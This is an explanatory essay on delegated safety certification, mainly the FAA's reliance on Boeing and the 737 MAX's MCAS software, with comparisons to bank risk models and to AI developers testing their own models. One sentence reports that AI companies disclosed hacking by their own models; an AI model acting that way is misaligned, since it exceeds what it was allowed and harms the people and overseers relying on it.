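# Delegated Certification in Aviation and Banking, and Its Lessons for AI Oversight

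## Why regulators let firms judge their own safety

In delegated certification, a government regulator lets a private person or company make safety findings that the law assigns to the regulator. The regulator keeps the legal authority and can withdraw the permission. American aviation has worked this way for most of a century. Boeing's own engineers check its designs against federal rules on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner before it enters service. Bank regulators adopted a related idea in the 1990s. They extended it in the following decade with Basel II, an international accord that let banks use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements, the minimum share of funding that must come from owners and can absorb losses.

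Letting firms judge their own safety drew heavy criticism in banking after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and in aviation after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Similar questions now come up about artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems also test them for danger.

Aviation has delegated certification the longest. The FAA's chronology of delegation starts in 1927, when fifty doctors were appointed to examine pilots. The first engineering "designees" (the FAA's word for anyone with delegated authority) followed in 1940. In 1950 Congress clarified the law, partly because the agency needed private expertise to keep pace with a growing industry. By 2004 there were about 13,600 designees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Aviation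 Safety* (2004) that they performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities. That share includes pilots' medical examinations and flying tests, so it does not measure how much of each new airliner manufacturers approved.

### What the firm knows and the regulator does not

Regulators delegate because firms know much more than they do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. A manufacturer's engineers have worked on a design for years by the time the regulator reviews it. A bank knows its borrowers and trading positions far better than any outside examiner does. *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010) attributes the use of banks' internal models in regulation to the complexity of finance, which by the 1990s had made it hard for regulators to see how much risk a large bank was carrying.

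The firm also has more people and more money than the regulator. At a March 2019 hearing, published by the U.S. Senate as *Senate Hearing 116-353*, Calvin Scovel, then inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, said FAA employees could not oversee every facet of an industry with more than 230,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said at the same hearing that ending delegation would require 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion a year, as the Associated Press reported in *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Elwell was defending his agency, and his estimate is for taking back all the delegated work at once, so it tells us little about the cost of keeping a few more critical items in government hands.

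Regulators also delegate to avoid delay. If FAA staff had to review everything directly, manufacturers would wait for each specialist to be available. Boeing officials told the GAO's auditors that designees had shortened certification times considerably.

*Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, a 2017 report by the FAA's staff unions, called management's statements that the agency was short of resources inaccurate and warned of the safety consequences of taking FAA engineers out of the critical path of certification. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) argued that the FAA could not judge modern aircraft well even with infinite resources, because its staff lack what he called "technical intimacy", the feel for a technology that comes from working on it daily.

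The bird-strike test shows why regulators rely on manufacturers' expertise. To show that an engine can survive swallowing a bird, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The rules require the bird to hit where the engine is most vulnerable, and that spot is hard to find. On most modern engines it is the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the worst stress to the blade's root. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots and argued that a faster bird would make the test less severe. The pilots' union doubted this, since aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. Settling the dispute requires knowing how a particular blade breaks, and its designers know that best. A regulator would need similarly detailed knowledge for the engine's many other tests and for the aircraft's many other systems.

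If regulators delegate because they lack money, Congress can fix the problem by funding more hiring, but more inspectors will not be enough if regulators lack hands-on knowledge. Downer's figures are somewhat better evidence for a lack of knowledge. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees for each FAA certification employee rose from about 3 to 11, and it passed 30 in some sections that handled the most complex systems. When Boeing certified the flight management system of its 747-400, FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while those responsible for familiar structures delegated the least. A uniform shortage of staff would not produce that pattern. Low pay might, if it kept software specialists in particular from joining the government, so the figures do not rule out a lack of money.

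### Three arrangements

A firm can judge its own safety under quite different legal conditions.

In aviation, an employee paid by the manufacturer can find that a part meets a rule, and that finding counts as the FAA's. Federal law lets the agency delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate, according to the FAA's guide to the programme. Since 2009 the FAA has delegated this work to whole company units under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The agency keeps legal authority. Under its 2004 policy, designees could not write rules, take enforcement action against manufacturers or issue the type certificate, which approves an aircraft design. The FAA can end a designee's appointment. It can also keep a single item for its own engineers, and Elwell told the senators that it sometimes does this in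 the middle of a project.

In banking, the regulator writes the legal formula for capital and sets the minimum, and the bank supplies some of the numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Nobody at the bank acts for the government. The bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its own numbers. If the supervisor withdraws that approval, the bank goes back to standard figures set by regulators, and usually to a higher capital requirement. Weber borrowed the phrase "benign big gun" for public power held in reserve like this. A Boeing engineer decides whether a part meets a fixed rule, whereas a bank's estimate changes the requirement itself, so each small reduction in measured risk lets the bank operate with a little less capital.

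In much of AI, firms assess their own models without government approval or delegated authority. A developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release it, and publishes the results or sends them to officials. Some recent laws require such reports, and a government may be able to fine a company that files a false one. But the government cannot withdraw permission to release a model if the developer never needed it.

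Critics of self-testing took up the aviation comparison because the 737 MAX had shown the danger of trusting a manufacturer. Forum AI's newsletter essay *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* drew the parallel explicitly. Interest grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking by their own models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet.

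### The case for delegation

After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives a considered defence of delegation. It notes that most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, and that doing so gives them access to expertise they would otherwise lack. With adequate oversight, the panel wrote, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety."

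That statement is conditional, and the panel found that the condition had not been met for the 737 MAX. The panel's members also came from the kind of agency that delegates. Christopher Hart, its chairman, wrote in his cover letter that the recommendations did not address whether Boeing's form of delegation was desirable in general. The review therefore supports the claim that regulators can delegate heavily and safely, but does not show that delegation makes aircraft safer than direct inspection would.

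Another argument for delegation is that if designees approve familiar technology, FAA engineers can concentrate on new and complex designs. The FAA holds this view, and the GAO's panel of 62 aviation experts agreed. The GAO's auditors found that the FAA supervised designees unevenly but found no systematic safety problems as a result, though incomplete FAA data on designees' performance limited their confidence in this finding. Downer's account of the 747-400 also counts against the argument, because in that case the FAA delegated most where the technology was newest.

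Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. As of March 2019, one passenger had died in a US aviation accident in the previous ten years, over millions of flights. That record is impressive, but it excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia to an aircraft the FAA had approved. Safety also depends on many things besides certification, such as pilot training and maintenance, so the accident rate alone cannot show how much delegation contributed.

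Some analysts add that a manufacturer has good reason to be honest, because a badly designed aircraft tends to crash soon, investigators trace the cause, and the manufacturer pays. *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* (Brookings Institution, 2019) describes this reasoning and notes that delegation is common well beyond aviation. For example, the US workplace-safety agency exempts employers from routine inspections if they join a voluntary programme, and the Department of Agriculture lets slaughterhouse employees do part of the inspection of hogs.

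### The case against

The most obvious objection to delegation is the conflict of interest. A designee who finds a fault may delay a project that the employer's profits depend on, and the employer decides the designee's pay and promotion. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, replied at the same hearing that the problems his board had seen generally came from how the FAA ran the system, not from the idea of delegation. Almost half a century later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees making findings for the FAA.

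Fear of a crash is supposed to counter this, but Brookings concluded that it did not at Boeing, which was reportedly under pressure to win approval quickly to satisfy Wall Street and keep up with Airbus. Fear of failure is probably an even weaker restraint in banking. Weber described how a bank failure hurts outsiders, through the public money spent on rescues and the damage to the wider economy. A bank that underestimates its risks therefore keeps the extra profit in good years and bears only part of the loss in a bad one.

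Delegation can also erode the regulator's own skill. Engineers learn a technology by working through its tests and failures, and an agency that hands this work to a manufacturer gives its staff fewer chances to learn. The review found that some FAA engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the 737 MAX. Brookings noted that higher salaries at companies such as Boeing make the problem worse by drawing experienced people away. The defence of delegation depends on adequate oversight, but oversight needs some of the same expertise whose scarcity led the regulator to delegate. Busy staff can also easily neglect supervision. In the seven years before the GAO's report, FAA headquarters had evaluated only 6 of its 18 designee programmes.

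The last objection is regulatory capture, which POGO, a watchdog group, defines as a regulator working to advance the interests of the industry it regulates, often at the public's expense. Capture can happen without bribery, through lobbying or the "revolving door" between an agency and the firms it oversees. POGO and Brookings both cited Ali Bahrami, who left the FAA in 2013 for a senior post at a trade association partly funded by Boeing and later returned as the FAA's head of aviation safety. His career shows how close the two sides were, but it does not prove that any decision changed as a result. POGO allowed that such cases might amount only to the appearance of a conflict.

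A Brookings article combined these objections into a rule of thumb that delegation is more likely to fail when the firm gains by withholding information, when complexity and limited resources make its work hard to monitor, and when the firm has political influence over the agency. The list is based largely on one disaster, so it is better read as warning signs than as a tested theory.

Regulatory capture is hard to guard against because a regulator that delegates needs some closeness to the firm. Downer argues that the FAA cannot fully assess an aircraft, so it assesses the people who build the aircraft and decides whom to trust. This trust grows out of long working relationships. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, studied programmes in which airlines voluntarily disclose their own violations to the FAA. They judged that the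 programmes could not work without trust, but found from an incident at Southwest Airlines that trust can also lead regulators to ignore warning signs.

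## How the FAA authorizes Boeing to approve its own work

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new Boeing model, Boeing needs three kinds of approval from the FAA. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate lets Boeing build copies of it under a quality system that the FAA has accepted. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a single finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Authorized companies can issue airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf for aircraft they build.

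Boeing got the 737 MAX approved under an amended version of the type certificate that the FAA issued for the original 737 in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA then examines only the changes and whatever they affect. A manufacturer can also ask to keep an older safety standard where meeting the current one would be impractical.

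Boeing asked the FAA for an exception to a rule on cockpit alerts for the 737 MAX. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the 737 had none. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff warned that meeting the current rule would cause considerable expense and delay, and would require more pilot training at airlines that already flew 737s. They also said they needed "buy-in" for the request from Boeing's own FAA-authorized employees. The FAA granted the exception. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, made the presentation public.

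Experts disagree about whether a new certificate would have made the aircraft safer. The Special Committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process asked a wide range of people in aviation, and they consistently said no (*Official Report of the Special Committee*, 2020). A Boeing engineer who had worked on the 737 MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid newer safety rules. The exception for cockpit alerts supports his claim about avoiding those rules. Even the committee wanted the FAA to look harder at how a changed part interacts with the rest of an aircraft and how changes add up over time.

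### From individual designees to a company unit

Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code allows the FAA to delegate and leaves it to write the rules for choosing and supervising the people who act for it. Before 2005 the FAA relied heavily on individuals called designated engineering representatives, some of whom were independent consultants while others worked for manufacturers. Boeing paid the designees on its staff, but the FAA appointed them and gave each a regular contact at the agency. In 2019 The Seattle Times interviewed a former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both this system and the new one. He said designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make.

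The FAA had also delegated work to whole companies since 1956, under several schemes. In October 2005 it published a rule, now in part 183 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, that merged them into the ODA programme. Companies had until November 2009 to switch. In *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General counted 84 authorizations in November 2010, compared with 135 organizations that held the older kinds in 2004.

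The new rule changed who chooses unit members. Even under the earlier company schemes, the FAA had approved each appointment. Under ODA, it approves the company's selection procedure, and after two years, or sooner if the company has shown it is capable, the company appoints members without the FAA's agreement. The company also supervises them, while FAA engineers check whether the unit as a whole is working properly and no longer have to review every member. The FAA argued that managing one organization is more efficient than managing many individuals. The rule also made failing to follow the unit's FAA-approved procedures manual a violation that could lead to civil penalties, which it mostly had not been under the older schemes.

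The change also put company managers between the unit members and the FAA. At Boeing, managers and advisers relayed certification questions, partly to limit the number of inquiries FAA specialists received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that these layers kept unit members from freely raising concerns with the FAA. The House committee's staff noted that the rules also didn't require unit members to report a concern about a design if it didn't involve a specific requirement.

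The FAA rarely removes someone who performs badly, and the process is slow. In one case, the FAA first had concerns about a designee's work in 1997, but his appointment did not end until January 2001. He was an individual designee under the older system, in which the FAA controlled designees directly, so direct control did not guarantee quick discipline either.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a different legal arrangement. It approves a manufacturer's design organization, whose engineers verify compliance on the company's behalf. The agency chooses which of those verifications to examine before it issues the type certificate. The engineers face the same commercial pressure as Boeing's, but no company employee acts for the regulator. Brazil's civil aviation agency accredits individual engineers to make findings for it, much as the FAA did before 2005.

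### From certification plan to signature

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show that its design meets hundreds of detailed rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Delegation lets one Boeing employee produce the evidence and another make the finding for the FAA.

The work starts with a certification plan, which sets out how Boeing will show, by test or analysis, that one area of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA and Boeing agreed on 93 such plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Special Committee. The FAA then decides which plans to delegate and which to retain, and it is supposed to retain whatever is new or critical to safety. That decision depends heavily on what Boeing tells the agency early on, and the plans varied in quality. In February 2016 a Boeing unit member complained in an email that some groups at the company described their testing in great detail and others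 gave no detail. He had "no confidence" that the FAA understood what it was accepting.

Before testing, Boeing checks that the article to be tested matches the design, and official flight tests can begin only after the FAA authorizes them. Boeing's engineers then run the tests and analyses and write up the results. If the FAA has delegated the finding, a member of Boeing's unit reviews the report and signs on the FAA's behalf that the design complies. FAA engineers may go through the data thoroughly, spot-check a few calculations or accept the report as it is. If the FAA has retained the finding, the unit can recommend approval, but an FAA engineer decides. Once the findings are complete, the FAA is supposed to review the designees' work according to risk before issuing the certificate.

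A dispute over the Boeing 787 shows that FAA managers can overrule the agency's own engineers on a retained finding. The 787 carries fuel in wings built largely of carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike. In late 2018 the company decided it could do without the foil and built about 40 sets of wings that way before the FAA had agreed. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change because its experts saw a greater risk of igniting the fuel. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. That June an FAA employee objected in writing that managers were delegating the system safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

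Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk, since it cannot deliver an aircraft without approval. Boeing waited for approval before delivering the altered 787s. The staff's account relies mostly on people who opposed the change, and it does not establish that the aircraft were unsafe. It does show how a company can make a refusal more expensive by building aircraft before it seeks approval.

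### The office that oversees Boeing

Boeing was the only company in the ODA programme with an FAA office of its own, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office near Seattle. The office's engineers made the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing, and they also supervised Boeing's ODA unit.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, only 6 of them senior. The inspector general's 2020 history of the certification counted 42, including 23 engineers and 3 inspectors. Both put the number of Boeing unit members at about 1,500, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. Supervising them took less work than that ratio suggests, because Boeing itself was responsible for reviewing each member's work. But the FAA engineers also had to make the findings that the agency had not delegated, and the office had assigned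 only two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

The FAA did not know whether this was enough staff. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) that the FAA had left its Boeing office, its largest for ODA oversight, out of the model it used to estimate staffing needs. An FAA manager said that Boeing was an unusual case and that the agency had wanted to improve other parts of the model first.

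### How much of the work companies approve

Critics often say that Boeing certifies 90 percent or more of its own work. Such claims are based on several official figures that measure different things.

| Share | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 2004 | All certification activities that designees performed for the FAA, including pilots' medical examinations | GAO |
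| About 90% | 2011 report | Compliance findings for one new design at an unnamed manufacturer | Inspector general, 2011 |
| About 90% | 2015 report | Design decisions for all the aircraft of an unnamed manufacturer | Inspector general, 2015 |
| 94% | 2018 | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft | FAA data in the House committee's report |
| 32%, rising to 87% | 2013 to November 2016 | 737 MAX certification tasks delegated to Boeing (28 of 87, then 79 of 91) | House committee |

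The familiar "about 90 percent" from 2015 therefore describes one manufacturer that the auditors did not name, not the 737 MAX specifically. Writing on AI auditing has also repeated a claim that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts. None of the official figures above supports that claim. They are shares of tasks, findings or decisions rather than parts, and the highest for the 737 MAX is 87 percent.

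All these percentages also treat every item as equal, so a minor cabin fitting can count as much as a flight control. For the 737 MAX, the change over time is more revealing than the final share. The FAA initially kept 59 of 87 tasks and ended up with 12 of 91. The Special Committee reported that the FAA initially kept 58 of 93 plans, and the difference between the two counts is not fully explained. The committee attributed the shift to the FAA's growing confidence in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less reassuring, finding that the tasks handed over included safety documents on MCAS, the new flight-control software, and that the FAA did not seem to let other companies accept their own certification plans as widely.

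### Warnings before the crashes

The inspector general's auditors had found weaknesses in the programme years earlier. Their 2011 report described a unit member who approved an aircraft's fuel system. FAA engineers said he had ignored language in the rules that made clear the aircraft did not comply. They wanted him removed, but the manufacturer took nearly a year to suspend him, and he kept approving data for the FAA in the meantime. To fill another post in a company unit, FAA managers approved the candidate who had drawn the most objections from their own engineers.

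The auditors also reviewed the FAA's audits of delegated companies from 2005 to 2008 and found 45 instances that suggested the agency had not read a certification plan carefully. One manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. These companies were still working under the older schemes, so the move to ODA does not explain the FAA's poor supervision in these cases.

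In 2012 the inspector general's office reported that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to hold Boeing to account. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, later gave the House committee an example. He said that before the FAA approved the 787 in 2011, one of its engineers had proposed a steel enclosure around the lithium batteries in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the engineer and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which accepted the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or emitted smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container. Collins's account of the internal argument is one man's testimony, but the National Transportation Safety Board also concluded that Boeing's assessment had missed the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice.

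By 2015 the auditors were finding that the FAA often checked the wrong things. About half of the 123 findings they reviewed from the agency's audits of five companies concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. In one case, FAA staff cited a company for using its marketing name on a technical document. Of 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on six oversight teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections the previous year, partly because the teams misunderstood the requirement. One inspector responsible for nearly 400 company employees had reviewed the work of 9. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been an appropriate sample.

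The FAA knew by then that Boeing's unit had a conflict of interest. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The settlement closed 13 enforcement cases and investigations. In an internal Boeing survey that November, 39 percent of the unit members who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the House committee's staff that they had known of the survey but did not consider the pressure a significant problem.

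FAA employees felt pressure too. If an engine on the 737 MAX broke apart, fragments could cut the cable that moves the rudder. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a proposal to approve the design unchanged, and in January 2017 an expert panel agreed that the proposal fell short of the minimum level of safety. Managers approved the design against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials. The FAA made this decision itself, so delegating less would not have prevented it.

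While these warnings accumulated, Congress and the industry pushed for more delegation. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to work with industry on its certification process. The FAA set up a committee led jointly by Bahrami, for the agency, and an adviser from Boeing's ODA organization. In May 2012 the committee recommended expanding the programme. In 2015 the FAA adopted an enforcement policy that favoured counselling and training over penalties. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification staff fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. Because the policy aimed to reduce penalties, the fall does not prove that safety suffered. However, the GAO found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked.

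In their February 2017 report, the FAA's staff unions said a planned reorganization would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They argued that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features. The FAA went ahead with the reorganization that July, four months after it approved the 737 MAX.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further. It created an office to improve the ODA programme and an expert panel to review it. It also required the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety. The act became law on October 5, 2018, and the first 737 MAX crash happened 24 days later.

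## How the 737 MAX flight-control software passed certification

In 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX as a changed version of its 737. The inspector general's history of the project (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) dates the initial application to January, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives June 30. The FAA approved the aircraft on March 8, 2017, by issuing an amended type certificate. Over those five years Boeing wrote and then greatly strengthened the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. When the FAA gave its approval, Boeing's safety assessment still described the earlier version of MCAS.

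### What MCAS did and how it grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would still handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (2020). At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose further, and the control column became lighter to pull, although FAA rules required it to become heavier.

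MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots normally move the stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft, or balance it so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered MCAS a new use of the stabilizer that the regulations had not accounted for.

Boeing at first intended MCAS only for tightening turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. It had already put a version on a military tanker based on the 767, so its engineers did not regard the software as new. Then flight tests showed that the 737 MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed with its flaps up, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it further. The Seattle Times reported in March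 2019 that a safety document given to the FAA listed the limit as 0.6 degrees, but that Boeing had raised it to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so one activation could now last about nine seconds instead of two.

In its own review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the larger movement as one of three MCAS safety issues. Another was that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The 737 MAX had two, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS did not compare them. The third was that MCAS could activate repeatedly. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up while the sensor still gave a false high reading, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and not to the total.

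### The crashes

Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, flew the first passengers on a 737 MAX in May 2017. On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several of the warnings he had seen but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

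The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for handling a stabilizer that moves without command.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more accidents over its service life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The figure became public at a House hearing a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes how the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. American Machinist, a trade magazine, reported in *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* that the calculated risk of death was more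 than twice the FAA's guideline. But the rates it printed differ by a factor of nearly 27, so at least one is probably wrong.

On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days later. The inspector general's office later concluded that the FAA's response to the crashes was in line with its usual process for assessing risk, HSToday reported. That process therefore allowed an aircraft to stay in service despite a forecast of 15 more accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA reconsider its policies on interim action after a fatal crash.

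### Why one sensor was enough on paper

Aircraft engineers list the ways a function can fail and classify each failure by its likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | MCAS failure in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | MCAS stops working |
| Major | Significantly more work or a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | MCAS activates wrongly in normal flight |
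| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, with serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | MCAS activates wrongly in a rarer, more extreme manoeuvre |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it | None from a single faulty sensor |

The ban on single failures applied only to the catastrophic class. Because Boeing rated a wrong activation in normal flight as major, it could rely on one sensor if it calculated that the failure would happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours.

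For the more extreme manoeuvres Boeing had to meet the hazardous limit of 1 in 10 million. It assumed that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range only one-thousandth of the time, and multiplied that fraction by the chance of a failure:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

By this arithmetic, equipment that failed once in 10,000 hours would still pass. That rate is ten times the limit for a major failure, so the more serious rating added no protection. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-thousandth figure came from FAA guidance on choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers did not normally use it to show a system was reliable enough.

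Boeing's ratings relied on the assumption that a crew would correct a wrong activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree. This assumption matched FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel found no studies to support it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

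The House Transportation Committee's staff found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. This was only one trial, and the typical response in Boeing's tests took four seconds. But it was still a warning, because the pilot was a professional tester and Boeing later increased the software's power at low speed.

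A whistleblower later ran informal tests with three crews, who took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify a moving stabilizer, according to a Senate Commerce Committee report. All three recovered the simulated aircraft, but they needed 49 to 62 seconds. The simulator was for an older 737 without MCAS, and the whistleblower was a critic of Boeing. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that four seconds was unrealistic, and the NASA study is better evidence for it.

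Boeing also considered the failure of MCAS mostly in isolation. A false angle-of-attack reading sets off other cockpit warnings, including one that the two airspeed displays disagree, and these can distract pilots from a moving stabilizer. Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered the angle-of-attack sensors only in the worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other was wrong. Boeing had rated that case catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it did not redo the analysis. It never did the same analysis for the more likely case of one faulty sensor.

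Boeing reasoned that repeated activations of the software were no worse than one, because the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time. Pilots who cut power to the stabilizer motor before retrimming would have to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they found that its wheel did not reproduce those forces.

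If Boeing had accepted that some crews would respond too late, it would have had to rate a mistaken activation of MCAS as catastrophic, and the rules would have prohibited relying on a single sensor. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Boeing's own safe-design instructions told engineers to remove a hazard or add a warning before relying on pilots to cope with it.

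### Four failures in the review of MCAS

Out-of-date documents, fragmented review, concealment and pressure on employees are separate problems with different evidence and remedies, though accounts of the 737 MAX often treat them as one failure of self-certification.

**Boeing did not update its documents when the design changed.** It based its formal safety assessment of MCAS on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speed. Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the certified aircraft used Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that the assessment did not need revising because high speed was the critical case. Some certification plans submitted to the FAA also left out the low-speed function. These omissions could occur without any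 intent to deceive, because nothing in the certification process forced Boeing to reopen the assessment when the software became more powerful.

**Nobody reviewed MCAS as a whole.** Boeing described it in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and different groups at the FAA received different pieces. The FAA also received summaries of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the summaries omitted important assumptions. Boeing did not check MCAS against the rule on equipment that pilots use, so it designed no tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. The panel believed that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded a special analysis of this new use of the stabilizer if they had known the details, and that the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' other means of raising the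 nose.

Delegation further limited the FAA's understanding of MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the system but delegated it to Boeing late in the process. FAA certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first got a full picture of how it worked.

**Boeing withheld information.** It had a financial motive to avoid simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised customers that 737 pilots could switch to the 737 MAX without it, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Minutes of a 2013 meeting, obtained by the House committee's staff, record a concern that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more training. Boeing later removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual.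 As a result, the FAA board that sets training requirements did not fully understand the software and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training said they did not. The inspector general blamed poor communication between Boeing and the FAA and within the agency, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737 MAX certification*. FAA guidance also allowed Boeing to keep most operating procedures in a manual that the agency does not approve, so Boeing could leave out a lot of information without breaking a rule.

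Boeing was less open about another fault after certification. An alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the 737 MAX fleet. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who had led the House investigation, wrote to the inspector general that Boeing kept building aircraft with the faulty alert and concealed the fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. This is strong evidence of concealment, but the alert was separate from MCAS and would not have stopped MCAS from activating even if it had worked.

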